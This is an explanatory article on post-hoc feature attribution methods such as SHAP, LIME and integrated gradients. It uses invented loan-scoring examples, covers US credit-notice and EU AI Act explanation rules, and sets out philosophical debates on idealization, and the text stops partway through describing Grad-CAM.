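# Post-hoc feature attribution: finding the features a model's prediction depends on

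## What feature attribution is and why people want it

Post-hoc feature attribution is a group of techniques in machine learning for explaining the predictions of a trained model. An attribution method takes the model and an input and returns a score for each part of the input. A large score marks a part that mattered a lot to the prediction, and a score near zero marks one that did not. Regulators see such explanations as a way to audit automated decisions, and companies hope to use them to oversee their products and to spot trends in their data, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) report in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*

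A predictive model is a function that takes some facts about a case and returns a number or a category. A lender's model might take an applicant's income, debts and payment record and return the probability that the applicant will repay. Each input variable is a feature, and the value the model returns is its prediction. Developers usually choose a general form with adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers so that the predictions fit past cases, here loans whose outcome the lender knows. The finished function may contain millions of these numbers, and a loan officer could not learn from reading them why the model gave a particular applicant a 0.38 probability of repaying.

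"Post-hoc" means that the explanation is computed after training, without changing the model. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) explain in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that post-hoc methods are attractive because they work on any model, so developers don't have to trade accuracy for legibility. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who in 2019 called for an end to the use of these methods because they can be "misleading and often wrong".

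### One score per feature

A model f takes an input x with n features and returns a prediction f(x). An attribution is a list, or vector, of n scores, φ = (φ₁, …, φₙ), one for each feature in order. Some methods give positive scores to features that pushed the prediction up and negative scores to features that pushed it down, while others give only the size of each feature's effect. Sorting the scores ranks the features, and the top of that ranking is the short list most users want.

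Three invented examples show what this looks like for different kinds of data.

A model might predict an average repayment probability of 0.70 across a table of loan applicants, but 0.38 for one of them. An attribution for that applicant might assign −0.18 to missed payments, −0.12 to existing debt, −0.05 to income and +0.03 to length of residence. These add up to −0.32, the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average. Many methods, though not all, guarantee a sum of this kind, a property called completeness.

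For an image, each pixel is a feature. A chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, too many to read the scores one by one, so software shows the scores as a heatmap over the image. A radiologist may feel reassured if the highest scores lie over a shadow in the lung, but has a reason to distrust the model, however accurate it was in tests, if they lie over the lettering that the scanner prints in the corner.

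With text, the features are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model that estimates how favourable a film review is, on a scale where 0.50 is neutral, might return 0.88 for the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". A possible attribution is "superb" +0.46, "thin" −0.19, "but" +0.08, "acting" +0.03, and zero for the rest. The word "but" is neither praise nor blame. It has a score because it changes how much "thin" counts, which a list with one number per word can't show separately.

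All three examples are local, meaning that each explains one prediction. A global attribution describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and it can highlight different features. Suppose a lender's model puts great weight on bankruptcy, but only one applicant in two hundred has gone bankrupt. Bankruptcy explains nearly all of that applicant's refusal but adds little to an average over all applicants. Analysts often build global scores by averaging the absolute values of local ones, but they can also compute them directly, for instance by shuffling one column of the data and measuring how much accuracy the model loses.

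Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. A model-agnostic method only feeds inputs to the model and records the outputs, so it works equally well on a decision tree and on a commercial system behind a web page. A model-specific method uses the model's internals, such as the layers of a neural network or the branches of a tree. This often makes it faster but limits it to one kind of model.

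The main families are these:

- Gradient methods measure how quickly the prediction changes as each feature changes slightly; one of them, Integrated Gradients, adds up these rates along a path from a reference input to the actual one.
- Relevance methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, start from the output of a neural network and pass shares of it backwards, layer by layer, until they reach the inputs.
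- Removal methods blank out or replace features and record how far the prediction moves.
- Surrogate methods, of which LIME is the best known, fit a simple model to the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single input and read the scores off the simple model.
- Shapley methods, including the widely used SHAP, borrow a formula from game theory and average each feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could join.
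- Sufficient-set methods return a set of features whose present values settle the prediction whatever the other features are; a relative called anchors accepts sets that settle it almost always.

Two attribution methods can rank different features highest for the same applicant and model, even if neither has a bug. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions. Each method's definition of importance depends on choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent and which reference input the prediction is compared with.

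### The demand for principal reasons

People use feature attribution to find the few inputs, out of many, that mattered to a prediction. How short the list should be and which mistakes are tolerable depend on the reader. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list with no false entries, because acting on a false entry wastes effort. The scientist would rather read a long list than miss a real interaction, and can use domain knowledge to weed out the false entries.

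For loan applicants in the United States, the short list is a legal requirement. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses a completed application to notify the applicant within 30 days. The lender must also give specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to receive them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, explains in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the lender must disclose the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The bureau doesn't set a fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons may relate only to factors that the system scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from the trade association America's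 Credit Unions, quotes the passage that makes it insufficient to tell applicants that they "failed to achieve a qualifying score".

The duty is light in that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". But the duty is stricter than it looks when the lender used a credit score. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. The CFPB does not accept those factors as a statement of why the lender refused the loan, because they explain only the score, which is one part of the process.

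The bureau does not require a particular method for choosing the principal reasons, but it describes two that it accepts. Both are forms of feature attribution, though the bureau doesn't call them that. In each, the lender compares the applicant's points on every factor with an average and reports the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The table applies both methods to an invented applicant who scored 140 points and needed 180.

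| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 45 | 47 | 2 | 62 | 17 |
| Existing debt | 30 | 42 | 12 | 44 | 14 |
| Payment record | 40 | 50 | 10 | 56 | 16 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 24 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| Age of automobile | 15 | 19 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Total | 140 | 182 | 42 | 200 | 60 |

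When this applicant is compared with applicants who just passed, the top four reasons are length of residence, existing debt, payment record and age of automobile. When the comparison is with all applicants, income comes first and age of automobile drops off the list. Income is missing from the first list because people who just passed had incomes about as low as this applicant's. The two columns of shortfalls describe the same applicant under the same scoring system and differ only in the comparison group. The CFPB accepts either group.

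The arithmetic is this easy because the total is a sum of points. Many modern models multiply features together or branch on them, so the effect of income depends on everything else in the application, and there is no fixed number of points for income to list in a table. Attribution methods try to supply such a number.

These duties remain under the amendments to Regulation B that the CFPB finalised on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. The law firm Orrick, in *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), lists three principal changes. The bureau removed the provisions on disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group more than others, whatever the lender intended. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted certain special-purpose lending programmes. The statement of reasons is not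 among the changes, and the bureau's commentary still contains the wording on principal reasons.

European law has a broader and vaguer counterpart. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, headed *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system. A person can require the organisation to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The wording covers the whole decision, including anything a human official added to the model's output. The right applies to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, with one category excepted. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)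 notes that the annex covers creditworthiness assessment and recruitment, among other areas.

It is not entirely clear when the right in Article 86 takes practical effect. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postpones the main duties for Annex III systems, in Chapter III of the Act, to 2 December 2027, according to its official text on EUR-Lex. The Omnibus does not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so on paper the right has applied since August 2026.

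But under a transitional rule in Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the Chapter III date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, the rule could keep a bank's existing credit model outside Article 86 well past 2027. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

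The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants the article to give people explanations that let them challenge a decision effectively. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local post-hoc methods could satisfy the article.

### What the model relies on, and what matters in the world

Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender that refuses credit must disclose the actual reason, for example "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what that factor has to do with creditworthiness. The notice therefore reports what the scoring system used, without establishing whether old cars have anything to do with unpaid loans.

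People often expect a single attribution score to show both what the model relies on and what matters in the phenomenon. The features a model relies on are those that would have changed its prediction if they had been different, or those that contributed most to it. The phenomenon is the part of the world the model's data come from, such as loan repayment or heart disease. For example, an attribution may correctly show that a loan-scoring system gives points for a newer car. An applicant who buys one may gain enough points to get the loan, but the purchase will not make them any better at repaying it, and the added debt may make them worse.

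Sarpong and Commey make a related distinction between attribution and causal analysis, which concerns what would happen if someone intervened to change a feature. They say most attribution methods measure associations relative to chosen reference data. The results are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state and which hold even less often. They consider confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

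This confusion is easy to make because it does no harm in some settings. Subhash and colleagues discuss a loan applicant and a heart patient, each with a list of features to change, and require that acting on either list should change the model's output. That is the right test for the applicant, since the output is the decision the applicant wants to change. But the patient's output is only an estimate of risk, and lowering it doesn't help the patient unless the changes also help the heart.

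## What it means for a feature to be essential to a prediction

A feature can be essential to a prediction in at least four senses, and attribution methods disagree partly because they measure different ones. In the definitions below, f is again the model, x is its input, and xᵢ is the feature being assessed.

- Local sensitivity is how fast the prediction changes when xᵢ changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay as they are. In symbols it is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at x.
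- A feature is necessary if changing it alone changes the prediction. That is, the model would return something else for some other value of xᵢ, with every other feature as it was.
- A feature is sufficient if fixing it at its present value settles the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Often no single feature can do this but several together can, and they then form a sufficient set.
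- Average contribution is how far the prediction moves when xᵢ joins a group of features that the model already has, averaged over the different groups it could join.

A feature can be necessary for a prediction even when the prediction is not sensitive to small changes in it. Suppose a model approves everyone who earns more than 30,000 a year and refuses everyone else. For an applicant who earns 50,000, the sensitivity to income is zero, because a small change in income would not alter the decision. Income is still necessary for the approval, because the model would have refused the same applicant at 20,000.

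### A loan score with two sufficient reasons

A very small model is enough to make the four criteria disagree. Imagine a lender that scores applicants with the formula

f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂

where x₁ is 1 for an applicant with a high income and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if somebody has agreed to guarantee the loan and 0 otherwise. The lender also records the postcode, x₃, but the formula doesn't use it. A score of 1 means approval and 0 means refusal. The last term keeps an applicant with both advantages from scoring 2, so the model approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor.

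An applicant with both a high income (x₁ = 1) and a guarantor (x₂ = 1) gets a score of x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ = 1. Neither feature is necessary, because the score would be 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 without the high income and 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 without the guarantor. Each is sufficient, because fixing either feature at 1 keeps the score at 1 whatever the value of the other. For example, when x₁ = 1, the score is 1 + x₂ − x₂ = 1. If the features can also take values between 0 and 1, the score's sensitivity to each feature is its partial derivative, which is 1 − x₂ for x₁ and 1 − x₁ for x₂. Both derivatives are zero for this applicant.

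A high income raises the score from 0 to 1 if the model doesn't yet have the guarantor and adds nothing if it does, so its average contribution is positive. The guarantor's average contribution is the same, because the two features are interchangeable in the formula.

High income is therefore essential to this approval by two of the criteria and inessential by the other two. Studying the model more closely would not resolve the disagreement, because the whole model is one line of algebra. The postcode is inessential by all four criteria, since it has zero sensitivity, is never necessary, does nothing to determine the prediction and contributes nothing to it.

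The verdicts also vary between applicants, though the formula stays the same:

| Applicant | Score | Sensitivity to income | Sensitivity to guarantor | Necessary | Sufficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High income and guarantor | 1 | 0 | 0 | Neither | Each on its own |
| High income, no guarantor | 1 | 1 | 0 | Income | Income |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 1 | Each on its own | Only both together |

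The refused applicant in the bottom row has neither a high income nor a guarantor. Each absence is necessary for the refusal, since either advantage would have brought approval. But neither absence is sufficient on its own, because an applicant without a guarantor could still be approved with a high income, and vice versa.

In most real models, a set of features may determine a prediction only approximately. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) therefore defines sufficiency and necessity with a tolerance, ε. Both definitions use a reference distribution, which supplies alternative values for the features. A set is sufficient if fixing its features and averaging the prediction over reference values for all the others gives a result within ε of the original prediction. A set is necessary if averaging over reference values for its features and fixing all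 the others gives a result within ε of the baseline, which is the model's average prediction when every feature varies.

Suppose the lender's model scores applicants 1 if they have a high income or a guarantor, and 0 otherwise. In the reference data, half the people have high incomes and half, independently, have guarantors, so the baseline, or average score, is 0.75. For an applicant with both, fixing income alone keeps the score at 1, so income is sufficient by itself. It is not necessary, because averaging over income while keeping the guarantor also leaves the score at 1. Only averaging over both features lowers the score to the baseline, so the smallest necessary set contains both. The paper recommends looking for a small set that is both sufficient and necessary, which for this applicant is the pair.

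A feature can be necessary under the simpler definition but not under the paper's. For the applicant with a high income and no guarantor, changing income turns an approval into a refusal, so income is necessary in the simple sense. But averaging over income gives 0.5, which differs from the baseline by 0.25, so under the paper's definition income alone is necessary only if the tolerance is at least 0.25.

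### Two correct explanations of one prediction

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* that a prediction can have more than one correct feature-based explanation, even if the model is trivial. Their first example is a hand-written rule for scoring film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0.

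A model that scores a review 0.7 if it contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice", and 0 otherwise gives "The movie was good, it was actually nice" a score of 0.7. One can argue that only "nice" matters, because it triggered the score, or that "good" matters too, because without "nice" it would have raised the score from 0 to 0.6. Some explainers look for a minimal sufficient subset, a set of features that yields the same prediction by itself and contains nothing redundant, and they return "nice". Shapley explainers, which compute average contributions, give 0.4 to "nice" and 0.3 to "good".

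The gap is wider for "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", which scores 0.9. The minimal sufficient subset is "very" and "good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". So "nice" has about three times the Shapley value of "very", even though the subset includes "very" and leaves out "nice".

Another of their models has the same structure as the loan score. It scores beer reviews for taste, and the words "good" and "refreshing" are each worth 0.6. If several positive words describe the taste, only the strongest counts. "Tastes good, refreshing" therefore has two minimal sufficient subsets, "Tastes" with "good" and "Tastes" with "refreshing", and many algorithms return only one of them. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 for each of the other two words. A reader couldn't tell from these values alone whether the score requires both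 "good" and "refreshing" or only one of them.

Suppose a stricter lender approves only applicants who have both a high income and a guarantor, so that f = x₁·x₂. For an applicant with both, average contribution again splits the credit equally between income and guarantor, as it does for the original lender. But now each feature is necessary and neither is sufficient. If the applicant's guarantor withdrew, the original lender would still approve the loan, but the stricter one would not.

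A minimal sufficient subset can also leave out features whose effects cancel. Camburu and colleagues take the review "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste" and a model that adds up the scores for the three aspects, 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. The minimal sufficient subset is "amazing" and "appearance", because smell and taste cancel, which a user might well want to know. The Shapley explanation includes the other words, but it gives "smell" 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, although the model weights all three aspects equally. The researchers suggest reading the two explanations together, which could let a user work out that the good smell and the bad taste offset each other.

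People's intuitions do not clearly favour one kind of explanation. Camburu and colleagues describe a user study by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, the inventors of SHAP, about three people whose joint payment equals the highest score among them. The scores were 5, 4 and 0, and every participant credited the three people with 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. But Lundberg and Lee did not report how many people took part or what instructions they received. The inventors of Integrated Gradients considered a similar problem, how to divide credit for the minimum of two numbers, 1 and 3. Their method gives all the credit to the 1, while the Shapley method gives each number half. They called the preference between these answers subjective.

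All of Camburu and colleagues' examples are invented. They argue that because nobody knows in advance how a trained network reaches its decisions, only hand-written rules can provide a known answer to compare with. The examples show that two correct explanations can exist, but not how often they differ in models that companies use. The two kinds of explanation coincide, for example, when a review contains just one of the phrases. Both explanations agree on the film rule itself but answer different questions about it, and a user who asks which words mattered could mean either.

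### Difference-makers and backups

Philosophers have long argued over the same puzzle about causes. *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007) describes a prince who breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball at it. The sultan's mother was standing by with another cannonball and would have smashed the jar if the prince had missed. On the simplest account, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. By that standard, the prince's throw did not cause the breakage, since the jar would have broken anyway, but nearly everyone finds this conclusion absurd.

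Strevens prefers an account adapted from the philosopher John Mackie. On this account, a factor is a cause if it is a non-redundant part of at least one set of true conditions that together guarantee the effect. The prince's throw, the position of the jar and the clear path to it guarantee that the jar breaks. Without the throw, the other two conditions don't guarantee this, so the throw is a cause. The throw is redundant in a larger set that also includes the sultan's mother, but it only has to be non-redundant in one set.

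The loan approval differs slightly because neither of the applicant's advantages is just a backup for the other, but the same rule applies. High income alone guarantees approval, and so does having a guarantor, so each is a non-redundant part of some sufficient set and counts as a difference-maker. The postcode is redundant in every sufficient set, so it doesn't count. By this rule, an explanation that names only income is true but incomplete, because it leaves out the guarantor.

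Scientists often deliberately build falsehoods into their models, which philosophers call idealizations. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes a related idea of Strevens's, the "minimalist" view that a good idealization keeps the smallest sufficient set of difference-makers and distorts only the rest.

The standard case is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. The law treats the particles as if they never interacted, though they do. At low pressure and high temperature, the interactions hardly affect the result. Physicists can check this by deriving a more exact equation with a series of added terms, each from a more detailed picture of the gas. Under those conditions the added terms become negligible, which leaves the ideal gas law. At high pressure the interactions matter, and physicists use a different law. Where the ideal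 gas law applies, its false assumption is harmless and even informative, because it makes plain that the interactions can be ignored, which the longer equation obscures.

Sullivan contrasts this with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, RIVM modelled nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This simplification put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and was later dropped. The model should not have distorted how far nitrogen from roads travels, because that distance makes a difference to who is responsible for the pollution.

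### Fleisher's defence of attribution

Critics of post-hoc explanation sometimes call it rationalization. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reconstructs their argument with LIME as the main target. LIME fits a simple linear model that computes a different function from the original model and sometimes makes different predictions. The critics argue that, because of these differences, the linear model probably can't give anyone significant understanding.

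Fleisher accepts that attribution methods have both defects but rejects the conclusion. The ideal gas law also misdescribes how a gas works and sometimes predicts its behaviour badly, yet learning it improves students' understanding of gases. If attribution methods are idealizations in the same sense, their inaccuracy isn't a fatal objection.

He supports the comparison with three benefits that idealizations share with LIME. One is simplicity, since a person with enough time could compute LIME's linear model with pen and paper. Another is that an idealization can show what doesn't matter. The gas law sets the effect of particle interactions to zero, and LIME greys out the regions of a photograph it treats as unimportant.

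The remaining benefit is focus. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population of bats to explain why vampire bats share food. Population size and sexual reproduction affect how bats evolve, so the biologists leave them out to isolate the long-run benefit of sharing. LIME similarly leaves out what would happen if a feature changed drastically. Fleisher thinks this serves loan applicants well, because they can probably make only small changes.

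This last benefit depends on a looser standard than Strevens's minimalist view, which allows only non-difference-makers to be distorted. In the bat model, biologists distort real difference-makers because they are interested in something else. Whether an attribution method counts as a good idealization may therefore depend on which standard one applies.

Fleisher argues that there is no objection in principle to the methods, not that they already work well. He acknowledges that LIME and SHAP can rank different features as most important for the same decision, that adversaries can fool some methods, and that successful uses may be rare for now.

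### Sullivan's three tests

Sullivan agrees that a falsehood in an explanation isn't automatically a defect, and that attribution methods resemble minimalist idealization in their aims. But she objects that Fleisher never establishes whether any particular method achieves those aims. To test this, she proposes a framework in which an evaluator considers what the explanation is for, what kind of idealization it uses and why that kind is legitimate, what rule would show that it has succeeded, and what users take away from it. An explanation can fail on any of these points. For example, advice on how to get a loan may leave out a feature the applicant can't change, such as race, even if that feature made the biggest difference to the refusal. The advice might still be good, but it would be a misleading explanation of the refusal.

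For the rule of success she offers three candidates. Let b be the original model and e the explanation model.

Sullivan's "map" test requires an explanation model e to reproduce every prediction of the original model b, so that b(x) = e(x) for every input x. Current methods fall short of this. She cites 2019 work by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the original model and LIME often scored lower. The test is harsh on LIME, which fits its linear model near one input and isn't meant to match the original elsewhere. The test also ignores which features the explanation names, so an explanation model could pass while relying on different features from the original.

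"Elimination" is the test closest to Strevens's own procedure. Let I be the set of features that are irrelevant according to the explanation. The test requires that removing any subset of I from the input X leaves the decision of the model b unchanged, so b(X − Y) = b(X) for every Y within I. The result depends on which features the explanation includes. The test's drawback is that someone has to run it separately for each decision.

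"Prob" relaxes either rule so that it need only hold with a probability above some threshold t. Sullivan thinks this could suit developers looking for bugs or bias. It suits applicants less well, because they want the actual reason for the decision, not the most probable one. She doubts that even a threshold of 0.8 would be high enough to identify causes.

She concludes that the leading methods suffer from "idealization failure" if their goal is minimalist idealization. The evidence for this is uneven. She knows of no experiment that tests elimination directly, and infers the failure partly from work in which Dylan Slack and colleagues deliberately hid their models' most important feature from both LIME and SHAP. That work shows that the methods can fail elimination, but not how often they fail on ordinary models. At a minimum, the burden of proof is now on anyone who uses Fleisher's comparison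 to defend a particular method.

### Elimination and the loan score

The loan model is small enough that we can run the elimination test by hand. For the applicant with both advantages, we remove income or the guarantor by setting it to 0. Removing the postcode can't affect the score.

| Features the explanation names | Features it declares irrelevant | Score without the irrelevant features | Result |
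| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | Guarantor, postcode | 1 | Passes |
| Guarantor | Income, postcode | 1 | Passes |
| Income and guarantor | Postcode | 1 | Passes, but one feature would do |
| None | All three | 0 | Fails |

The minimalist preference for the fewest difference-makers rules out the third row. That leaves two explanations, one with only income and the other with only the guarantor, and the test gives no reason to prefer either.

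This applicant's score has zero sensitivity to every feature, so an analyst who treated zero sensitivity as irrelevance would reach the explanation in the bottom row. Checking whether each feature is necessary on its own leads to the same mistake, because removing income or the guarantor alone leaves the prediction unchanged, while removing both changes it. The rule therefore has to cover every subset of the supposedly irrelevant features, including all of them at once.

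The test also depends on what "removing" a feature means. If it means setting the feature to 0, removal changes nothing for the refused applicant, whose income and guarantor features are already 0. An explanation that names no features then passes the test, even though a high income or a guarantor would have secured the loan. Strevens warns against this reading in his discussion of causes: "Removal here is not negation". For him, removing a condition means no longer assuming anything about it. If income could be anything, the refusal no longer follows, so income is relevant. The guarantor is relevant for the same reason. Under this definition, only an explanation that names both features passes for the refused applicant, and the results in the table stay the same.

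A more basic worry is that minimalist idealization assumes a clean division between what matters and what doesn't. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* identifies this as an assumption about the system being studied, namely that scientists can isolate the contributions of its relevant features from those of its irrelevant ones. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* argues that many explanatory models distort their subject as a whole, including the relevant parts. Both works are about science in general, but the loan formula has a version of the problem. For the applicant with both advantages, income adds 1, the guarantor adds 1 and the product term subtracts 1. The formula doesn't assign that subtraction to either feature, and whether the guarantor is irrelevant depends on whether income stays in.

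Sullivan suggests that researchers could use several methods side by side instead of searching for a single minimal explanation. Chemists similarly use two models of chemical bonding with conflicting assumptions, because each captures something the other misses. A set of explanations might also be harder to manipulate, since Slack and colleagues found that attacks designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But someone would have to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and research on users suggests that seeing several at once can confuse and overload them. She therefore suspects the approach may be useful only to engineers auditing a model.

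## Methods that use gradients or pass relevance back through the network

A neural network computes its prediction in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Computing a prediction this way is called a forward pass. A backward pass starts from the prediction and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, back to the inputs. It gives the derivative of the prediction with respect to every feature at once, however many there are. Developers already need backward passes for training, so attribution methods that use them are easy to add and need little computation.

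### Gradients and saturation

The gradient is the list of partial derivatives of the model's output, one per feature. The simplest method in this family uses the gradient, or its absolute values, as the attribution. It measures only local sensitivity, which is how strongly the output responds to small changes in each feature.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, which gives xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. The idea comes from linear models. If a score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the derivative with respect to x₁ is the weight w₁, so the product w₁x₁ is what the first feature adds to the score. In a non-linear model, the derivative acts as a weight only for small changes around the input.

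The loan model f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ shows how both methods can fail. For the applicant with both advantages, at (1, 1), the gradient with respect to each feature is 0, and so is its product with the feature's value. Both methods therefore wrongly give neither feature any credit for the approval.

This problem is called saturation. The prediction rises as a feature changes, then levels off before the feature reaches its value in the input, so the gradient there doesn't reflect the earlier rise. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the prediction rises from 0 to 1, levelling off at x = 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, even though x is the only feature and must be responsible for the whole change.

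Gradient times input can also produce scores that add up to more than the prediction. The stricter lender requires both advantages and computes f = x₁x₂. At (1, 1), each derivative is 1, so each feature scores 1 and the total is 2, although the prediction is 1.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan address saturation with integrated gradients, a method that accumulates the gradient along the whole path from a baseline x′ to the input. The baseline is an input that represents the absence of signal, such as a black image. Choosing a baseline is a problem in itself, but for the loan model we can use (0, 0), an applicant with neither advantage.

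The method then moves from x′ to x in a straight line. A number α records how far along it is, so the current point is x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. At each point the method takes the derivative with respect to feature i. It averages these derivatives over the path and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

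For the applicant with both advantages, the path consists of the points (α, α). The derivative with respect to income, 1 − x₂, equals 1 − α along this path, so it falls from 1 to 0 and averages 1/2. Income changes by 1, so its attribution is 1/2. The same calculation gives an attribution of 1/2 for the guarantor.

These scores add up to 1, the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. This property, called completeness, holds in general. Let g(α) be the prediction at the point α on the path. By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the sum gives the total of the attributions, so that total equals f(x) − f(x′).

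Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method to satisfy a set of axioms, because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. Besides completeness, they ask for the following:

- Sensitivity. If the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different predictions, that feature must get a non-zero score. Plain gradients fail here because of saturation.
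- A companion rule gives zero to any feature that the function doesn't depend on, such as the postcode in the loan model.
- Implementation invariance. Two networks that return the same output for every input must get the same attributions, however different their insides are.
- Linearity. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry. If two features play interchangeable roles in the function and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they get equal scores.

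The straight line is preferred because it treats the features symmetrically. Suppose the path for the loan applicant instead raises income from 0 to 1 first and then adds the guarantor. Income gets an attribution of 1 and the guarantor gets 0. The total is still right, since completeness holds for every path between the same endpoints, but the split depends on which advantage the path adds first.

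The 2017 paper overstated its claim that the axioms single out integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point to counterexamples published since and give four sets of axioms that each identify the method uniquely within a defined class of attribution methods.

Software replaces the integral with an average over m points. Sundararajan and colleagues' formula includes the end of the path but not its start, so with one step the only point is the input itself. The result is gradient times input, which gives the loan applicant's income a score of 0. Four steps give 0.375, twenty give 0.475 and a hundred give 0.495. The researchers found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the approximation using completeness.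 If the scores don't add up to the difference in predictions, they should take more steps.

The table compares the three methods on the two lenders. The first score in each pair is for income and the second for the guarantor.

| Lender and applicant | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original lender, both advantages | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
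| Original lender, high income only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Original lender, neither | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Stricter lender, both advantages | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The top and bottom rows show a drawback of completeness. Integrated gradients gives the same scores whether the lender required both advantages or would have accepted either one. The plain gradient distinguishes the two lenders, but only by giving zeros for the lender that would have accepted either. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients does not address interactions between features.

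The method can still expose faults in a model. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given biological target, it gave identical scores to several atoms in the same molecule even though they had different neighbours. This happened because the architecture did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they require, the method showed that the word "charles" was a trigger for yes/no questions.

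### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

In deep networks, the gradient can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs, so saliency maps of images look speckled. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages the gradients computed for the noisy copies. The user chooses σ, the standard deviation of the noise. A larger σ gives a smoother map that is less specific to the input.

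Sarpong and Commey point out that there are two versions with different meanings. Averaging the signed gradients gives exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, which averages the original model's predictions over the same noise, but averaging the absolute gradients doesn't give the gradient of any smoothed model.

The two versions give different results on the loan model. Around (1, 1), the derivative for income is minus the noise added to the guarantor's value. The signed version averages this to 0, so the saturation problem remains. The absolute version gives each advantage a score of about 0.08 if σ is 0.1 and about 0.16 if σ is 0.2, so the size of the score reflects the noise setting more than anything about the loan.

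Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, a type of image model whose layers slide small pattern detectors across the picture. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image one detector responded. Grad-CAM proceeds as follows:

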